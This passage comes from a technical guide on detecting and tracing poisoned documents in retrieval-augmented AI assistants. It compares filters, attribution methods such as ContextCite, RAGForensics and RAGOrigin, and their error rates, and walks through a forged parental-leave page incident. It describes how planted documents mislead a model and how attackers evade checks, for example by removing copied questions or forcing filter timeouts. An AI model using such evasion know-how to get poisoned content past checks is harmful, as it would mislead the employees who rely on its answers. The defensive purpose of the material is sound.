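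$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.05)^3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.75)^3 \approx 21\%$$

even if the checks are independent within each group. An attacker who makes only careful attempts gets past all three 42% of the time.

Checks that use the same text tend to fail together, because one change to the text can weaken all of them. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from the PoisonedRAG passages, miss rates rose for six of the eight filters they compared. The forged leave page is a more extreme case, since it gets past perplexity, clustering and groundedness checks.

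As with models that grade documents, a check adds more protection if it uses a source the attacker can't edit. To measure the benefit, a developer can run every check on the same test attacks and count the attacks that every check misses.

Requiring two of three checks to agree before blocking an answer reduces false alarms. With independent checks that each flag 2% of good answers and miss 20% of attacks, this rule blocks 0.12% of good answers but misses 10.4% of attacks. The rule makes sense only for checks that detect the same harm. A detector of hidden instructions and a detector of private data will rarely flag the same answer, so requiring both would let most attacks through.

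### Delay and streamed answers

Checks on retrieved documents can run in parallel if none needs another's result, and the user then waits only for the slowest one. For example, an injection classifier that takes 400 milliseconds and a clustering filter that takes 125 milliseconds add 525 milliseconds if they run in sequence, but only 400 if they run in parallel. A groundedness check can't start until the model has generated at least part of the answer.

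Holding an answer until it has been checked conflicts with streaming, in which the application displays each word as the model produces it. Suppose the model produces the first word after half a second and the complete answer after eight seconds, and the check takes another 1.5 seconds. The employee can start reading after half a second with streaming, but has to wait 9.5 seconds if the application holds the answer until the check finishes.

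The application can stream the answer and withdraw it if the check fails, but by then the employee may have read it or copied it into an email. It can also check each sentence before displaying it. This shortens the wait, but a sentence can be misleading until the next one appears. For example, "You get 16 weeks of leave" may be followed by "unless you are in your first year".

The developer can choose a method based on the possible harm. An answer about office locations can appear immediately, while an answer that states a leave entitlement can wait for the full check. Web addresses and images need a rule that applies before anything is displayed, because in the Copilot attacks, withdrawing the answer after it appeared would have been too late. Actions such as sending an email should wait until every relevant check has finished.

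### When a check is unavailable

A check can crash, exceed its time limit or lose its connection. If three checks each fail to respond to 0.1% of requests, about 0.3% of answers, or 60 a day, will lack at least one verdict. The application has to block these answers or allow them without the missing verdicts.

If the failures are random, allowing them adds little risk. Sixty answers involve 300 retrieved documents, and if one document in 10,000 is poisoned, the expected number of poisoned documents among those 300 is 0.03. But an attacker may be able to cause the failure, for example by planting a document so long that the filter times out on it, and failures would then happen mostly when the check is needed.

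The choice should therefore depend on what the check protects. If a permission check fails to complete, the application should withhold the document, and if a check on an outgoing email fails to complete, it should not send the email. If a perplexity filter fails to complete, the application can continue, record that the documents were not checked, and check them later. For a leave question, it can also use a smaller set of sources, such as pages that the personnel department published, or show the employee the official page without a written answer.

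### Removing documents and rerunning the question

When someone reports a wrong answer, a developer first has to find out which documents caused it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between sources that cause a statement and sources that support it. Tracing looks for causes, while a groundedness check looks for support. If a model misreads the leave policy and writes "6 weeks", no document supports the answer, but the policy page still caused it.

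The simplest test is to remove one document from the saved context and rerun the question. In their experiments, Dahal and Xiong kept the remaining documents in the same order and did not retrieve replacements. A replacement could change the answer for a reason unrelated to the removed document.

Removing one document at a time can fail when several documents have the same effect. If five forged pages each give 6 weeks, the answer stays the same whichever one the developer removes, so none of them appears responsible. The developer also has to test each document alone and remove documents in groups. Five documents have 32 possible combinations, which is manageable, but 20 documents have more than a million.

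ContextCite estimates each source's effect from a small sample of these combinations. It splits the context into sources, usually sentences, and removes a random selection of them, keeping each one with a probability of one half. It then calculates how likely the model would be to write the original answer from what remains. After repeating this, usually at least 32 times, it fits the formula

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

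Here $f(v)$ is the probability of the original answer, $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't, $b$ is a constant, and the weight $w_i$ is the score of source $i$. If the answer "6 weeks" has a probability of 90% and the forged sentence has a weight of 5, removing that sentence lowers the probability to about 6%. The fitting method sets many weights to zero, because only a few sentences usually matter. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

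Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on contexts with an injected instruction, and ContextCite ranked the injection as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But a high score shows only that a source influenced the answer, not that the source is malicious. For example, if the assistant correctly answers "16 weeks", the official policy should have the highest score.

The method still has difficulty with redundant documents. If any one of five forged sentences is enough to produce the bad answer, a random selection leaves out all five only once in 32 runs on average, so the answer may never change in a short test. The method also needs the probability of the original answer, which some commercial services do not provide.

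Other methods try to reduce the computation required. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of removing each source, partly by using a smaller model to choose which sources to test on the large one. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) looks for a simple substitute that predicts the effect of removing a source.

### Methods built to find planted documents

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics as the first tracing system for RAG. The system starts from a user's question and the wrong answer they reported. It retrieves the top documents and has a language model judge whether each one is meant to produce that answer, whether or not the answer is true. It removes the documents the model flags and retrieves again, repeating until it has a full set of unflagged documents.

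Zhang and colleagues then rerun the question. If the wrong answer persists, they conclude that an attack did not cause it. But an error that disappears wasn't necessarily caused by an attack. An honest but outdated handbook that gives 6 weeks also supports the reported answer, so the method may remove it. RAGForensics can identify a document that produces a wrong answer, but someone still has to find out whether its author meant to deceive.

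*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, a later method from largely the same team. It first decides how far down the retrieval ranking to look. It takes the documents in groups of five, runs the question on each group, and stops when half of the groups tested don't produce the wrong answer. If the top five produce the wrong answer "6 weeks" and the next five don't, it examines ten documents. This can find planted documents that ranked too low to reach the original context but would move up once someone deleted the others.

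RAGOrigin then gives each document $u$ three scores. $ES$ is the similarity between its embedding and the question's. $SC$ measures how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the document, and $GC$ measures how well it can predict the wrong answer. The method puts the scores on a common scale and averages them:

$$RS(u) = \frac{\overline{ES}(u) + \overline{SC}(u) + \overline{GC}(u)}{3}$$

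A clustering step splits the documents into two groups and labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned. One group will always score higher, even if no document is poisoned, so the company also needs evidence that an attack took place.

TRACE works before the model writes an answer, so it needs no complaint. It calculates how strongly each word or part of a word in a retrieved document affects the model's tendency to begin "Yes, the answer is:". If $x_i$ is a token's embedding and $y$ is that phrase, the influence is the size of the gradient:

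$$\text{Influence}(x_i) = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P_\theta(y \mid x_{1:n}) \right\rVert_2$$

A large gradient means that a small change to the token would greatly change the probability of the phrase. TRACE looks for influential phrases that recur in several documents, such as "6 weeks" in four planted pages. It repeats the calculation with each such phrase as the target, and raises an alarm if the same influential words still recur. The recurring words often reveal the attacker's answer, which investigators can search for in the rest of the corpus. Like the internal-signal methods for checking answers, TRACE needs access to the model's weights.

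The next table gives the error rates. The first three rows count documents, while the TRACE row counts whole sets of retrieved documents.

| Method | What it needs | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, as tested for *Who Taught the Lie?* | The context and the probability of the answer | 24–36% | 24–36% |
| RAGForensics | A reported question and wrong answer | At most 2.7% | At most 3.2% on attacks with a chosen answer; 54–87% on refusal attacks in the later test |
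| RAGOrigin | A reported question and wrong answer, and a small open model | At most 3% | Under 1% |
| TRACE, balanced setting | The answering model's weights | 13% | 12% |

ContextCite's rates are lower than its 95% success at finding injections, which is an easier task. Finding an injection means ranking one injected instruction first, while this task requires correctly labelling every planted document when an attacker has added five.

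RAGForensics did badly on jamming and trigger attacks because the instructions in the planted documents also misled the model that judged them. These attacks still succeeded on 55–97% of questions after the experimenters removed every document RAGForensics identified. When they instead removed the documents RAGOrigin identified, none of the nine attacks in the main tests succeeded on more than 1% of questions. RAGOrigin took about two seconds per complaint on a machine with eight graphics processors.

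Both teams also tested their method against attackers who knew how it worked. Attackers tried to fool RAGForensics by adding the correct answer to their documents or by claiming that the documents supported it, but its error rates stayed below 5%. When attackers padded their documents with unrelated or specially optimised text, RAGOrigin still found every planted document on Natural Questions, and its false-positive rate rose to at most 4%.

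These results may still be too optimistic. Kumar and Sahaym found that the PoisonedRAG passages in both evaluations contained the target question word for word, including all 500 passages they checked for RAGOrigin. Two of RAGOrigin's three scores measure how closely a document matches the question, so the copied question should directly help it find planted documents. The third score, for predicting the wrong answer, depends less on the copied question. Used alone on Natural Questions, it missed at most 1% of the planted documents but flagged up to 15% of the genuine ones.

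Like the clustering filters, TRACE can raise false alarms when genuine documents agree. Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on 17 sets of documents in which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, and it raised a false alarm in 39% of the tests. A stricter setting lowered the overall false-positive rate to 7.7%, but an assistant that answers 20,000 questions a day would still produce about 1,500 false alarms daily. TRACE is also not designed to detect a single forged document, because it looks for repetition.

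The base rate of forged documents is much higher when tracing follows a complaint. Suppose RAGOrigin examines ten documents, one of them forged, with a false-positive rate of 3% and a miss rate of 1%. On average it flags 0.99 forged documents and 0.27 genuine ones, so about 79% of flagged documents are forged, compared with 0.8% for the filter at the start of this section. That is good enough to guide an investigator, although about one in five flagged documents is genuine.

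### One incident from complaint to retest

Suppose an employee reports that the assistant told her she would get 6 weeks of parental leave, although a colleague had 16. An investigator first asks the personnel department for the correct figure, because both tracing methods assume that the complaint is honest. If an attacker reported "16 weeks" as wrong, RAGForensics would look for documents that support 16 weeks, and the company could delete its own policy. The personnel department confirms 16 weeks, and the developer temporarily restricts the assistant to pages published by the department when it answers questions about leave.

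The investigator opens the trace and reruns the question with the saved documents, 20 times for each version of the context.

| Documents in the context | Runs that answer "6 weeks" |
|---|---|
| All five | 18 of 20 |
| Without the official policy | 20 of 20 |
| Without the guide to filing a request | 18 of 20 |
| Without the page on returning to work | 17 of 20 |
| Without the page on sick leave | 18 of 20 |
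| Without the forged page | 0 of 20 |
| The forged page alone | 20 of 20 |

The forged page caused the bad answer. Its provenance record shows that an engineer's account created it on 3 March. Someone may have stolen the password, or the engineer may have copied an old draft by mistake, so the record doesn't prove that the engineer wrote the page. The investigator checks the login records, questions the engineer, and reviews everything else the account has published or edited since February.

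The investigator next searches the traces for other affected answers. The assistant retrieved the page for 140 questions, and 52 of its answers gave 6 weeks or a return date based on that figure. The investigator also follows the links from the page to any search notes, cached answers and stored memories that may repeat the figure. The company writes to the employees who received wrong answers, because some may have already booked childcare and correcting the corpus will not alert them.

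The investigator first saves a copy of the page and its edit history as evidence. The administrator then deletes the page from the wiki, since otherwise the ingestion software would add it again at the next update, and deletes its chunks and embeddings from the index, along with the affected cached answers and memories. If the attacker had edited a genuine page instead, the administrator would restore the last correct version.

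A wrong answer that doesn't come from an attack needs a different fix. Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose adding a correct text written to rank among the top documents for the same question. A company can often get the same result by rewording its official page to match how employees ask about leave, which avoids adding another copy that could go out of date.

The retest must retrieve documents again, unlike the test that identified the cause, because deleting the forgery lets another document into the top five, and that document could also be forged. The developer repeats the employee's question, rephrases it, and asks related questions, such as when she is due back at work. Twenty correct answers are weak evidence of a fix, because a wrong answer that appears up to 14% of the time has at least about a 5% chance of not appearing in 20 runs. With 100 runs, the 14% falls to 3%.

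The developer also puts a copy of the forged page in a separate test corpus and checks whether any new filter or publishing rule stops it. The same test includes ordinary questions about leave, to check that the change doesn't block genuine pages. The developer then adds the original question to the set that the company runs after every change to the model, the retriever or the corpus.

### Official guidance

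Official guidance covers the same stages in general terms. OWASP's 2025 entry on vector and embedding weaknesses recommends accepting data only from verified sources, auditing the corpus for poisoned content and keeping detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter. NIST's 2025 report on attacks suggests that application designers assume prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted text.

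In *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from other countries tell operators to log inputs, watch for changes in the system's behaviour and prepare an incident response plan. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, includes RAG poisoning. Investigators can use the catalogue's names in their records so that other organisations can recognise the same kind of attack.
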